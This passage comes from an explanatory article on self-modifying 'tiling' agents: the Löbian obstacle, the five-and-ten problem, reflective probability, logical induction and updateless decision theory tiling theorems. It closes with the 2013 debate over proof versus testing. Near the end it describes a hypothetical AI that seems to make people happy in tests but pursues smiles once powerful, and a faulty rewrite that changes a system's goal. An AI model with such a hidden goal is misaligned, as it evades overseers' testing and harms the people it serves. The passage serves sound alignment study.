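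A real successor's effects may go on indefinitely, so Fallenstein and Soares also consider a sum of utilities over all future steps. Let EU(a, t) be the expected utility that action a brings at step t, on a scale from 0 to 1. "Action a is at least as good as the fallback" then compares two infinite sums, but it is equivalent to a statement about finite ones:

For every T and T′: Σ_{t≤T} γₜ × EU(a, t) + Σ_{t>T} γₜ ≥ Σ_{t≤T′} γₜ × EU(fallback, t)

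The left side assumes that a brings the maximum utility of 1 at every step after T. The right side assumes that the fallback brings nothing after T′. If a is really worse, the left side will still be smaller for some T and T′. For example, suppose the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and a brings 0.4 at every step while the fallback brings 0.5. When T is 3 and T′ is 5, the left side is 0.475 and the right side is about 0.484, so the claim is false.

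A false claim of this form fails at particular finite values, just as a broken "never" rule fails at a particular step. So if the utilities and weights are fractions a program can calculate, Fallenstein's descending sequence of theories lets each agent trust the next one's proofs about expected utility, with no limit on the number of rewrites.

### A fixed standard, an improvement or the maximum

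An agent that reasons about expected utility could use any of these action criteria:

| Criterion | What the agent must prove before taking action a |
|---|---|
| Fixed standard | EU(a) ≥ 10 |
| Improvement on the default | EU(a) ≥ EU(default) |
| Maximum | EU(a) ≥ EU(b) for every available action b |

The fixed standard is the simplest because it concerns only the action the agent takes. It works less well when the successor will learn something the builder doesn't know. Suppose A0 sees the forecast and takes any schedule it can prove is worth at least 10. In a wet year it might choose a schedule worth 10 when doing nothing would be worth 13. In a dry year it might find no schedule worth 10 and end up with 8. A1 can then guarantee only 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 10 = 8.8, which is below 10, so A1 can't approve a successor that uses the same standard. The designers could set separate standards for dry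 and wet years, but in a more complicated world they would have to foresee everything a successor might observe.

Comparing with a default solves this problem because the default's value changes with new information. A1 can approve A0 as long as A0's default is at least as good as A1's. But this criterion sets no minimum on expected utility. If a flood means that doing nothing will lower utility by 50, an action that lowers it by 49 meets the criterion. An agent can also satisfy the criterion forever while making only tiny improvements.

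Maximizing expected utility is the hardest criterion to pass on. Suppose the best watering schedule has an expected utility of 17, A1 could carry it out directly, and building A0 lowers the utility by 1. Even if A0 chooses perfectly, building it yields only 16. Building A0 is therefore not the best action, so a sound theory can't prove that it is. A1 also can't carry out the best schedule unless it has proved which one is best, so it may do neither.

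Giving A0 a forecast that A1 lacks makes it worthwhile for A1 to build a successor, but A1 must then compare A0 with every other successor it could build. One of these is a table that lists the best response to each forecast and needs no search. Even if nobody knows what the table contains, it is among the alternatives, and A0 can match it only by making the best choice after every forecast. A1 would have to prove in advance that A0 will do so. Even if A0 acts only on proofs that its choice is best, its search for a proof may fail, so A1 would have to prove that the search always succeeds. For a hard problem, this may mean solving the problem first.

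In special cases A1 can avoid this work. The lever in Schmidhuber's example had a known maximum reward per cycle, so the machine could rule out better alternatives without examining them. Without such a shortcut, a chain of agents that all require proof that their choice is the best is likely to stop at the first hard problem.

A more modest version is to choose the option with the highest proved lower bound, as A0 does on the farm. If A1 uses this rule and has already proved a bound of 14 for some schedule, it will carry out that schedule itself, because building A0 guarantees only 10. A1 can fix this by giving A0 the list of bounds A1 has already proved. Building A0 then also guarantees at least 14, if the construction itself doesn't reduce utility. But A1 can't prove that A0 will find anything better, so the two options tie, and the designers have to tell A1 to break ties in favor of building.

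### The five-and-ten problem

To show that an action is an improvement or the best one available, an agent has to make claims about actions it won't take. In the register example, A0 only had to prove that the action it took would achieve the goal. Claims about actions not taken can mislead an agent even if its theory is sound.

Suppose an agent can take either a $5 note or a $10 note. It first searches for a proof of the sentence X: "If the agent takes the $5, it gets 5, and if it takes the $10, it gets 0." If it finds a proof, it takes the $5; otherwise, it takes the $10. The rule seems harmless because X, if true, would make the $5 the better choice, and X looks false.

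But suppose X is provable. The agent will find the proof, if its search is long enough, and take the $5. It then gets 5, so the first half of X is true. The second half is about what happens if the agent takes the $10, which it doesn't, and in standard logic an "if … then" sentence is true whenever its first part is false. So X is true. The agent's theory can follow this reasoning from the agent's source code, so it proves "if X is provable, then X". By Löb's theorem, it proves X. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5. (Critch's bounded version of the theorem covers searches with a length limit.)

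The proof contains no mistake, and X is true because the agent doesn't take the $10. The theory also proves "if the agent takes the $10, it gets 10", which follows from the value of the note. The agent ignores this sentence because its code searches for X first. If the code searched first for a proof that the $10 is better, the agent would take the $10. In a more complicated agent, the choice could depend on the order in which the search happens to find proofs, and the designers might not notice. A builder comparing two designs could go wrong in the same way. "If I build the other design, the result will be worth 0" might be true only because the builder won't build it.

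One remedy is the chicken rule, which makes the agent immediately take any action it proves it won't take. A sound theory then can't prove that the agent won't take the $10, because the agent would respond by taking it and the theorem would be false. The agent therefore can't use this theorem to show that the $10 is worth 0. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a similar remedy, epsilon exploration, for agents that are uncertain about mathematics. The agent takes every possible action with some small probability, so it has evidence from simpler versions of itself that tried each one. But some actions are irreversible. If the agent can shut down for good and tries this with a probability of 0.1% at each decision, it has a 63% chance of shutting down within 1,000 decisions.

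Fallenstein and Soares's EU avoids the problem differently, because it is a function of the action. The EU of taking the $10 is 10 whether or not the agent takes it. Schmidhuber's ⊕ notation does the same when it replaces a single bit of the machine's memory. This works as long as nothing else depends on the agent's code. Suppose the agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself, with the payoffs from Critch's example. A function that changes one player's move and leaves the other's fixed will rate defecting 1 point higher than cooperating, whatever the copy does. But the copies always make the same move, so they would get 2 each by cooperating and 1 each by defecting. Causal decision theorists accept defection here, while evidential decision theorists think it is a mistake.

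### Proofs that start from probabilities

Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, objects that an agent's proofs about its environment are no more reliable than statistical calculations. The agent can't conclude anything about future observations without assuming prior probabilities, which he considers arbitrary. It must assume that its memory is reliable even to find a correlation between its actions and observations. Hibbard makes an exception for proofs in pure mathematics, which don't depend on observations.

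The farm shows what Hibbard means. Suppose watering every morning produces 16 tonnes in a dry year and 11 in a wet one. If A0 assumes a 0.6 chance of a dry year, it can correctly prove that watering has an expected utility of 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 11 = 14. But if the chance is really 0.1, watering has an expected utility of 11.5 and doing nothing has 12.5, so A0 makes the worse choice despite its valid proof. An agent that got 14 from a calculator would make the same choice, so Hibbard is right that the proof adds no certainty about the harvest.

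Fallenstein and Soares's paper contains a possible reply. They agree that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical environment, but they consider it a natural tool for reasoning about the source code of future versions. A1 can prove from A0's code that A0 will do nothing unless it has a proof that a schedule is at least as good. This proof doesn't use the 0.6, so it remains valid if someone corrects the figure to 0.1. If A1 can also trust A0's proofs, it can conclude that building A0 won't add errors of reasoning to the error in the forecast, and the same holds for every later successor. This is a good reason to use proofs about code, but it doesn't make the probabilities more accurate. Hibbard's point about memory still applies, because a proof about A0's code is useful only if the hardware runs that code correctly. Fallenstein and Soares include the chance that it doesn't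 in P(∗), which someone has to estimate.

Hibbard also argues that agents don't need to face the Löbian obstacle. The universe can hold only a finite amount of information, and he estimates that it will have at most 2 to the power of 10¹²⁴ possible states over the next trillion years. A theory about a finite set of objects can replace "for every object" with a long list of cases and settle every sentence by calculation. Such a theory is consistent, and Hibbard notes that it can't express its own consistency in Gödel's way, because it has codes for only finitely many proofs.

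But A1 needs to reason about A0's proofs. Line 3 of its argument refers to whatever A0 might prove, and Hibbard points out that an agent can produce proofs too long to have codes in the finite theory. A1 could instead check every situation A0 might face, but it would be doing all of A0's work in advance. Hibbard accepts that the lists would be far too long to write out and that designers would have to use equations and procedures as shorthand. He compares checking this shorthand to verifying any other algorithm. The comparison seems too optimistic when the algorithm is a successor that acts on its own proofs, because a short argument about all of its actions would again require a reason to trust those proofs.

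Hibbard and Orseau also worry about how much computation proofs require. Hibbard thinks that requiring logical certainty makes a system too inefficient to behave intelligently. Orseau told Muehlhauser that Levin's universal search is already impractical, even though it can test each candidate program by running it. A Gödel machine has to search for a proof about each candidate. Very roughly, Orseau said, this turns an exponential amount of computation into a double-exponential one. For a problem of size 10, that would be the difference between 2¹⁰, which is 1,024, and 2¹⁰²⁴, a number with 309 digits.

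Orseau suggested restricting the machine to proofs that simulate the future up to a fixed horizon, using a given model of the world. These proofs are easier to check, and the simulation always finishes. They suit a candidate program that needs little computation, such as one that only presses a lever. But if a successor is meant to think for years, the builder would have to simulate all of that thinking before deciding whether to build it.

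## Trusting a successor by probability instead of proof

Even if a builder can't prove that its successor's conclusions are true, it may be able to judge how likely they are. In line 4 of the register example, A1 inferred "the action achieves G" from "A0 can prove that its action achieves G". In a probabilistic version, if A1 knew that A0 gave its action a 99% chance of achieving G, A1 would give it about the same chance.

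To reason like this, A1 has to assign probabilities to mathematical statements, because what A0's code will do is a mathematical question. Standard probability theory can't represent this kind of uncertainty, as in the box of ramps example. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) addresses this difficulty. A1 also needs probabilities for statements about probabilities, because A0 will act on its own probabilities and A1 has to judge them in advance.

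### A probability function that refers to itself

Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász studied a function P that gives a probability to every sentence, including sentences about P. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced their result.

They require P to be coherent, which means that it gives probability 1 to every theorem of a theory T and that its other probabilities fit together. For example, P(φ) and P(¬φ) must add up to 1. A coherent P amounts to spreading a total weight of 1 over the models of T, the mathematical structures in which T's axioms are true. P(φ) is the weight of the models in which φ is true. This P is uncertain only about sentences that T neither proves nor disproves, so it doesn't yet describe a reasoner that is unsure of a theorem because it ran out of time to prove it.

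The language of T gets a new symbol for P, and the reflection principle connects the symbol with the function. For every sentence φ and all fractions a and b:

If a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

The P outside the quotation marks is the actual function, and P('φ') is the theory's own expression for the probability of φ. If the probability of φ is 0.42, the agent is certain that it lies between 0.41 and 0.43, and within every narrower range around 0.42. MIRI called this a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem, because the language now has a symbol that gives each sentence's probability, though not its truth, to any desired precision.

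*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* gives an example that shows why the principle leaves out exact values. Let G be the sentence "G has a probability below 0.3". If P(G) were below 0.3, the agent would be certain of that, so it would be certain of G, and P(G) would be 1. If P(G) were above 0.3, the agent would be certain that G is false, and P(G) would be 0. So P(G) is exactly 0.3. The agent knows the value is extremely close to 0.3, but if it knew the exact value, it could conclude that G is false.

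The proof that such a P exists starts with any coherent P and lists everything the reflection principle requires an agent to know about it. T has no axioms that fix what the new symbol means, so the list can't contradict T, and some coherent function P′ therefore assigns probability 1 to everything on the list. P′ describes P correctly but may describe itself incorrectly, so the proof needs a P that can serve as its own P′.

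A fixed-point theorem supplies one. In such theorems, a rule assigns a set of points to each point, and under certain conditions some point must belong to its own set. John Nash used one to prove that games have equilibria. The conditions hold here because a weighted average of two coherent functions is coherent, and a weighted average of two functions that can serve as P′ can also serve as P′. The rule must also behave well in the limit, which it does because the principle uses < and not ≤. If a sequence of functions approaches P and P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, the later functions in the sequence also give φ a value between a and b.

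### Why the reflection principle doesn't justify building an equal

When Yudkowsky presented the result, he warned that it did not resolve the Löbian obstacle. He wanted a version that a program could compute, and a worked account of a self-modifying agent using it. A fixed-point theorem shows that P exists without giving a way to calculate it. No program can calculate a coherent P for a theory as strong as PA, because we could use the program to settle every sentence of arithmetic consistently, which Gödel's results rule out.

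A1 also can't always rely on A0's probabilities, even if both use P. Suppose A1 wants to reason that if A0 gives a sentence a probability of at least 0.3, then the sentence has a probability of at least 0.3. This fails for G. If G's probability is at least 0.3, then G is false, so under that condition A1 should give it a probability of 0.

A1 doesn't know which sentences A0 will act on, so it needs a general statement about A0's probabilities and can't just exclude odd sentences like G. The reflection principle holds for P one sentence at a time, but according to *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, a post on the Alignment Forum, P can't assign positive probability to the combined claim that it is coherent and that a general form of the principle holds. The procrastination paradox also has a probabilistic version.

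### Why Löb's theorem fails for probabilities

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in April 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't carry over to probabilistic reasoning. The closest counterpart would replace "φ is provable" with "φ has a probability of at least 0.9":

If T ⊢ (P('φ') ≥ 0.9 → φ), then T ⊢ φ.

Let φ be 0 = 1. The system can prove that 0 ≠ 1, so it can prove that 0 ≠ 1 has a probability above 0.9. If it can also prove that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, it can prove that 0 = 1 has a probability below 0.1. The condition "P('0 = 1') ≥ 0.9" is therefore provably false, so the system proves the conditional for 0 = 1 without proving 0 = 1. In PA, the corresponding conditional expresses PA's own consistency, which PA can't prove.

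When probability replaces provability, Löb's proof fails at D3, the principle that whatever is provable is provably provable. The probabilistic version of D3 holds only with a small margin. An agent that gives a sentence a probability of exactly 0.9 can be certain that this probability is above 0.899, but not that it is at least 0.9.

Suppose the system proves that φ is true if φ has a probability of at least 0.8, and let L be the sentence "if L has a probability of at least 0.9, then φ". Following the steps of Löb's proof, the system can prove that φ is true if L has a probability of at least 0.901. To prove L, it would have to prove the same statement with 0.9 in place of 0.901. The gap of 0.001 can be made smaller, but not zero.

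Armstrong's argument removes a barrier but doesn't give A1 a reason to trust A0. His example is a sentence the system can already disprove, but A1 needs to rely on sentences it hasn't settled. A1 also shouldn't accept "if φ has a probability of at least 0.9, then φ" for every φ, because it expects some of those sentences to be false. It needs to know that at least 90% of them are likely to be true. Demski and colleagues credit Armstrong with the observation but note that he didn't prove a tiling result.

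### What logical induction adds

Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Soares and Jessica Taylor introduced a computable method for assigning probabilities to logical sentences in *Logical Induction* (2016). A logical inductor runs like a market in sentences. On day n it sets a price P_n(φ) between 0 and 1 for each sentence φ in a finite list, and a share in φ is worth 1 if φ turns out to be true. The price is the inductor's probability for φ.

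The market also has traders, which are programs that buy and sell shares. The inductor must set its prices so that no efficient trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. This condition is weaker than coherence, which requires a reasoner never to accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Demski and colleagues say logical induction aims for beliefs that are not easy to exploit in this way, since a bookmaker who has done more mathematics can always win some bets.

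One of the paper's theorems is about self-trust. With a fixed threshold p and a fixed margin δ, it states:

E_n[ 1(φ_n) × Ind_δ(P_{f(n)}(φ_n) > p) ] ≳ p × E_n[ Ind_δ(P_{f(n)}(φ_n) > p) ]

Here φ_n is the sentence under consideration on day n, f(n) is some later day, and E_n is the inductor's expectation on day n. The term 1(φ_n) is 1 if φ_n is true and 0 if it is false. Ind_δ is 0 when the later probability is at most p, and above p it rises steadily, reaching 1 at p + δ. The sign ≳ means that the left side may fall short of the right, but by an amount that shrinks to zero as n grows.

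Suppose p is 0.9 and the inductor now assigns a 20% chance to later giving φ a probability clearly above 90%. It must then assign a probability of at least about 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 to φ being true and its later probability for φ being that high. So if it learned only that its later probability would be that high, it would assign φ a probability of about 90% or more, even without access to the reasons behind the later estimate.

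If the inductor kept giving too little weight to its later probabilities, a trader could profit by buying at today's low prices and selling once the price of φ rose above 0.9. The trader could repeat this indefinitely, which the inductor's prices must not allow.

The gradual rise of Ind_δ deals with sentences like G. The later price of the sentence "on day f(n), this sentence has a price below 0.9" will tend to settle very close to 0.9. With a sharp threshold, trust would fail at a price just above 0.9, because the sentence would then be false. With a margin of 0.01, a price of 0.9001 has a weight of only 0.01, so such cases hardly count.

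This is much closer to what A1 needs, since the later self has thought for longer and reaches conclusions the earlier self doesn't predict. But the theorem holds only in the long run, with no guarantee for day 100 or day 1,000,000, and a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. A builder may have to decide only once whether to trust a successor, before the builder's own beliefs have settled.

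The theorem is also about what the later self believes, but A1 is deciding whether to let A0 act. A0 could have accurate beliefs and a harmful goal. Even with the right goal, A0 has to estimate the results of actions it won't take, and such estimates caused the trouble in the five-and-ten problem.

### Choosing a policy before observing

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport consider actions directly and ask when an agent that maximizes expected utility would want to overwrite its own later choices. Their agents use updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. Such an agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before it observed anything.

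Without UDT or something like it, an agent may want to change itself even if its reasoning is perfect. In counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × (−$10) + 0.5 × $100 = $45, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of $0.

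Agents that use causal or evidential decision theory refuse to pay once they see heads, because paying is then a pure loss. If they could rewrite themselves before the toss, they would install a rule that makes them pay, so their decision theory doesn't tile. A UDT agent pays anyway and has nothing to gain from the rewrite.

*Pitfalls of building UDT agents* questions how far this argument goes, asking what the agent should do if the predictor keeps coming back for another $10 on the same toss. The usual case for UDT is that other agents would modify themselves to act like UDT agents from then on. This supports keeping commitments only about future tosses, because a causal decision theorist who has already seen heads gains nothing by becoming someone who pays. UDT also keeps commitments about past tosses.

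In the formal model, an observation o includes everything in the agent's memory. A policy π is a table that lists one action for each possible observation, and π* is the agent's actual policy. Dai proposed two versions of the theory:

UDT 1.0: π*(o) = the action a with the highest E(u | π*(o) = a)

UDT 1.1: π* = the policy π with the highest E(u | π* = π)

E is the expectation under the agent's prior (the probabilities it started with), and u is utility. UDT 1.0 fills in one line of the table at a time, while UDT 1.1 chooses the whole table at once.

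The difference between UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 matters when an agent has to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice and asks again. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If a UDT 1.0 agent thinks there is a 20% chance that its other choice is green, it expects 0.2 × $10 = $2 from green and 0.8 × $5 = $4 from red. It therefore presses red, even though pressing green both times would earn the most. UDT 1.1 compares complete policies, so it presses green both times.

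### Two short tiling theorems

Some actions in the model are self-modifying, so they overwrite lines of the policy table. Each one has a double that looks the same from outside but leaves the table unchanged. For example, a robot that can solder a new chip into its own circuits can also pretend to. If we replace every self-modification with its double and fill in the choices it would have forced, we get what Demski and colleagues call the effective policy. This policy produces the same outward behaviour without any self-modification.

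The first assumption, Policy Fairness, is that utility depends only on the effective policy. Some assumption like this is necessary, because an environment could punish agents for not modifying their code. It follows almost immediately that UDT 1.1 tiles. Any self-modifying policy is worth exactly as much as its effective policy, so no self-modifying policy can be better than all the others.

This agent never has to trust itself, because it chooses every later action at the start. Demski and colleagues are dissatisfied with the result for that reason. The result doesn't account for the Vingean principle, and no powerful agent could work out all its future choices in one calculation.

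UDT 1.0 makes each choice only when it comes up, but its coordination problem can give it a reason to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues rule this out with a condition called Policy Coordination. It requires that if a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each action in that policy, judged separately, must also look at least as good as the agent's own action.

Suppose the agent strictly prefers to rewrite itself after some observation. Its effective policy is worth the same as its actual one, so by Policy Coordination the harmless double must look at least as good as the rewrite, which contradicts the strict preference. The proof is valid, but the authors call the assumption bold and unjustifiable because it comes close to assuming that the agent considers its own decisions good.

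### A theorem about choices the agent can't foresee

The paper's main theorem again concerns UDT 1.0. The farm example shows how it works. In spring, the agent can rewrite its code so that in summer it will water every morning, which would yield 14 tonnes. Otherwise, its summer self will choose the schedule. Watering when the soil is dry would yield the most, 17 tonnes, but the spring agent doesn't know that its summer self will choose this. Suppose nothing else the agent does in spring affects the harvest.

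The proof uses five assumptions:

- Limited Self-Modification: each rewrite forces exactly one later choice, which can't itself be a rewrite. Fixing the summer schedule qualifies.
- Fine-Grained Fairness: a rewrite is worth the same as its harmless double, given that the agent makes the forced choice anyway.
- Faith in Joint Argmax: the agent values "whichever choice is best" at least as highly as the best choice it could name.
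- Action Coordination: the agent is certain that the summer choice that looks best on its own is also the one that looks best when it compares spring and summer choices together.
- Knowledge of Decision Procedure: the agent is certain that it will choose by the UDT 1.0 rule, though it need not know what the rule will select.

The proof starts from the value of the rewrite and moves step by step to the value of leaving the code alone:

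| Line | What the agent evaluates | Tonnes | Compared with the line above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rewriting its code to water every morning | 14 | |
| 2 | Pretending to rewrite, given that it will water every morning | 14 | Equal, by Fine-Grained Fairness |
| 3 | The best spring action without a rewrite, given that it will water every morning | 14 | At least as high, because pretending is one of the options |
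| 4 | The best spring action without a rewrite, given the best summer schedule it can name | 17 | At least as high, because watering every morning is one of the schedules |
| 5 | The same, given "whichever schedule is best in the joint comparison" | 17 | At least as high, by Faith in Joint Argmax |
| 6 | The same, given "whichever schedule the UDT 1.0 rule selects" | 17 | Equal, by Action Coordination |
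| 7 | The best spring action without a rewrite | 17 | Equal, by Knowledge of Decision Procedure |

The value never falls from one line to the next, so no rewrite that meets the assumptions can be better than the best action that leaves the code alone. An appendix proves the same conclusion from a simpler form of Faith in Joint Argmax and a stronger coordination assumption, that knowing one choice never changes which other choice is best.

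The agent only has to know the rule behind its summer choice, without foreseeing the choice itself, as the Vingean principle requires. It also never has to prove that its later conclusions are true, so the Löbian obstacle doesn't arise. But the question of trust reappears at line 5, where the agent has to place as high a value on a choice it can only describe as on one it can name.

Suppose the spring agent knows that its summer self will search for the best schedule, but suspects that the search will sometimes fail. It therefore values the unknown result at 13 tonnes. Watering every morning is worth 14, so it rewrites its code to do so and gives up the 17 tonnes it would have got. The agent loses out because it underestimated its later self, even though its goal and decision rule are sound.

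Demski and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They compare the assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. The proof also requires the agent's probability distribution to assign probabilities to statements about itself, because some of its expectations contain other expectations. They suggest the framework of Christiano and his coauthors for this, but no program can compute it either.

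The theorem doesn't cover the changes a self-improving system would have most reason to make. A program that doubles the speed of its search alters many later choices that it cannot identify in advance, which violates Limited Self-Modification. In the model, rewrites also always work. The theorem rules out only a strict preference for rewriting. If a rewrite ties with the best alternative, the agent may choose either, so the designers would have to tell it to leave its code alone.

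### Allowing the agent to misjudge its later choices

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned note on the website of a researcher who appears to be Eduard Kapelko, weakens the assumption at line 5 so that the agent may undervalue its later choice by up to some amount ε. The proof uses the assumption only once, and no later step magnifies the error, so a rewrite can look better than the alternative by at most ε. On the farm, the agent values its later choice at 13 instead of 17, so ε is 4. The rewrite looks better by 1, which is within the limit.

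In the note's next setting, the agent faces the same kind of decision repeatedly and learns from the results. Under further assumptions, its average error over all rounds so far tends to zero. This can happen even if large errors never stop. Suppose the agent undervalues its later choice by 4 tonnes in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and makes no other errors. Over 10,000 rounds it makes 100 errors, and the average error is 0.04 tonnes per round. But a single error may be enough for the agent to make a permanent change, after which there may be no similar rounds to learn from.

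One of the further assumptions is that the agent's spring and summer choices are statistically independent, meaning that learning one wouldn't change its probabilities for the other. The note offers two ways to do without this assumption. The agent can accept guarantees that cover only some situations, which may not include the best one, or it can commit to trying every combination of actions infinitely often, though less and less frequently. Under Fine-Grained Fairness, it can test a rewrite without performing it, by voluntarily making the choice the rewrite would force. It still has to try every ordinary action, and some may be irreversible too.

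### Updateless agents that are still doing mathematics

Demski and colleagues would like to base a more realistic theorem on logical induction, but UDT relies on the agent's initial probabilities. A logical inductor's initial probabilities are close to arbitrary because it has not yet done any mathematics, so the agent would be keeping commitments it would have made when it knew almost nothing.

Demski and colleagues want agents to treat the results of calculations much as an updateless agent treats evidence, which they illustrate with a biased coin. The predictor in counterfactual mugging chooses the bias at random and shows the agent some practice tosses. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after the tosses it actually saw, an agent using UDT 1.1 estimates the probability of heads from them and pays if it is below 10/11, the point at which the expected cost (10/11 ×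 $10) equals the expected gain (1/11 × $100). If the predictor instead averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should pay regardless of what it saw. So an updateless agent can learn from evidence in the ordinary way unless its choice affects what happens in situations where the evidence was different.

To do this, they need something to serve as an observation when an agent is only thinking. They propose using the agent's complete list of probabilities. But a sentence stating the whole list is far longer than any sentence on it, so the inductor doesn't assign it a probability.

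Sam Eisenstat's Bayesian Logical Induction adds rules for these long sentences. If the agent assumes that it will have certain probabilities tomorrow, it must use those same probabilities today under that assumption. Today's probability must also equal the average of tomorrow's possible values, weighted by their chances. If φ has a probability of 0.3 today and will have either 0.1 or 0.7 tomorrow, the agent must give 0.1 a chance of 2/3 and 0.7 a chance of 1/3.

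These rules hold every day, while logical induction's self-trust theorem applies only in the long run. But they are easy to satisfy in a useless way. An agent meets the averaging rule if it is certain that its probabilities will never change, even though it then considers every actual change impossible. Demski and colleagues conclude that more rules are needed and conjecture that some such set would yield a tiling theorem for UDT 1.0, but they have not proved one. An earlier attempt by Martín Soto and Demski did not produce a tiling theorem, and they don't consider the version of UDT it produced very good.

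### Heuristic arguments that might trust themselves

In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu study arguments that give estimates instead of proofs. Such an argument treats two things as unrelated until someone finds a connection between them. For example, near a million, about one number in 14 is prime. If the primality of n and n + 2 were unrelated, the 100,000 numbers after a million would contain about 520 pairs of primes that differ by 2. But if n is odd, so is n + 2, which makes the two more likely to be prime together. Allowing for this and similar connections raises the estimate to about 690.

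A system built on heuristic arguments might be able to trust itself where a proof-based system can't. Löb's proof relies on theorems staying proved, but a heuristic estimate can change whenever a new argument appears. To trust its later self, the system would only need to expect that self's estimates to be right on average. It might also estimate how well an unfinished search is likely to turn out, which is what the spring agent on the farm needed to know. This remains a suggestion, because Christiano, Neyman and Xu had no general algorithm for combining heuristic arguments.

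A builder would also have to be careful about which errors it assumed to be independent. Suppose A0 will make 100 decisions, each with a 1% chance of being wrong. The chance that all 100 are wrong is 1 in 10²⁰⁰ if the errors are independent, but 1 in 100 if they all come from one axiom that has a 1% chance of being false.

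## Whether a self-improving system needs proof or testing

When programmers change software, they usually test the new version instead of proving anything about it. A self-improving system could do the same, and then it would not have to prove that its successor's theorems are true, so the Löbian obstacle would not arise. In October 2013, Yudkowsky argued about this with Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, and Dario Amodei, then a biophysicist and later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had called the meeting, and Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* is the transcript.

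### Why Yudkowsky distrusted testing

Yudkowsky wanted rigour only in the part of an AI that decides how it changes its own code, because a single error there could alter what the system aims at from then on. He was content for a vision system, for example, to be trained by ordinary statistical methods, because it would supply beliefs rather than choose actions.

He argued that a system tends to be able to detect its mistaken beliefs. If the farm's watering program wrongly predicts rain, the soil stays dry, and the program can compare its forecast with the result. But if a faulty rewrite makes the program maximize the water it uses instead of the harvest, it will use a great deal of water, as it predicted, and nothing it observes will count as a mistake by its new standard.

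Yudkowsky trusted statistical guarantees as far as their assumptions held. If 1,000 items drawn at random from a barrel all work, the next one has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. (Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such cases, gives 1 in 1,002.) But this assumes the next item comes from the same barrel. Yudkowsky thought a superintelligent AI would operate in conditions that no test of a weaker version had covered.

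He gave the example of an AI that makes people happy in each of 10,000 tests. Its goal is to produce smiles, and while it is weak, it can do this only by making people happy. Once it is able to cover everything with smiling faces, it does that instead. The AI's goal hasn't changed, and it can tell a smile from happiness, but the programmers misunderstood what it was doing. More tests of the weak version would not have helped them, because an AI with the goal of making people happy would have behaved the same way.

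Each rewrite also adds another chance of a critical failure. If failures are independent, a system needs a failure rate of about 1 in 100,000 per rewrite to have a 99% chance of getting through 1,000 rewrites. To show this by testing, with 95% confidence, the designers would need to test each rewrite about 300,000 times without a failure.

### What Steinhardt and Amodei disputed

Steinhardt doubted that an AI relying on such a coincidence would ever become powerful. Even a weak system must handle constant change, such as Google moving its home page to a new address, so a design that can't cope with change would fail early. He wanted the kind of robustness he saw in the brain, where hardly any decision comes from a single place. Amodei added that many potentially dangerous AIs might first make crippling mistakes about how the world works.

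Yudkowsky answered that an AI must work to be safe, but can work without being safe. This is a good reply, because the AI that produces smiles needs accurate beliefs about the world to get as far as it does, and the everyday changes it survives test those beliefs but not its goal. But he also claimed that statistical testing could not give even a 90% chance that a superintelligence would behave well, and he offered no calculation for that figure.

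In Open Philanthropy's transcript, Amodei describes two ways to react to the complexity of a general AI: try harder to get formal guarantees, or move away from them and think statistically. The two sides were closer than this suggests. Yudkowsky wanted theorems about the AI's reasoning, such as a proof that a rewrite will not add another independent chance of error. He didn't want to describe the outside world in logic, so Hibbard's objection to proofs about the environment doesn't affect such theorems. Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, compared the task to sending a robot to Mars, where engineers test some parts, prove properties of others and add spare hardware. Steinhardt replied that Mars is an unusually simple environment, and that harder ones would require more than formal proof.

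Amodei thought the disagreement depended on transparency, meaning how well programmers can see what an AI is computing and why. Programmers who could read the AI's goal directly would not have to infer it from 10,000 tests. Yudkowsky agreed that if transparency proved easy, the whole problem would be much easier than he expected.

Yudkowsky also said he wasn't predicting that Löb's theorem would stop anyone from building AI. He called the Löbian obstacle "not a big obstacle to AI" and said that a future theory might avoid it. He valued it because it was precise enough for other people to work on, and he said the tiling agents paper already gave an example of a theory that might get around it. Steinhardt had heard this disclaimer several times but took it to mean that the obstacle was small. A test-based system that improves itself without meeting the obstacle is therefore not evidence against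 Yudkowsky's view, which depends on how much confidence the tests can give.

### Rewrites that are easy to verify

In the comments on Muehlhauser's LessWrong post *the inefficiency of theoretical discovery*, Steinhardt gave another reason to doubt that the obstacle matters. An AI chooses its own rewrites, so it can choose ones that are easy to verify. He suggested dividing the possible states of the world into a finite number of groups and listing, for each group, every group the new code could lead to next. The list may also include groups that the code couldn't lead to.

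For example, a controller might fill a 100-litre tank for the farm. At each step, an open valve adds up to 20 litres and the crops use up to 20. A proposed new controller opens the valve only when the tank holds less than 70 litres.

| Water in the tank | Valve | Possible groups at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Low (under 30 litres) | Open | Low, middle |
| Middle (30 to just under 70 litres) | Open | Low, middle, high |
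| High (70 to 100 litres) | Closed | Middle, high |

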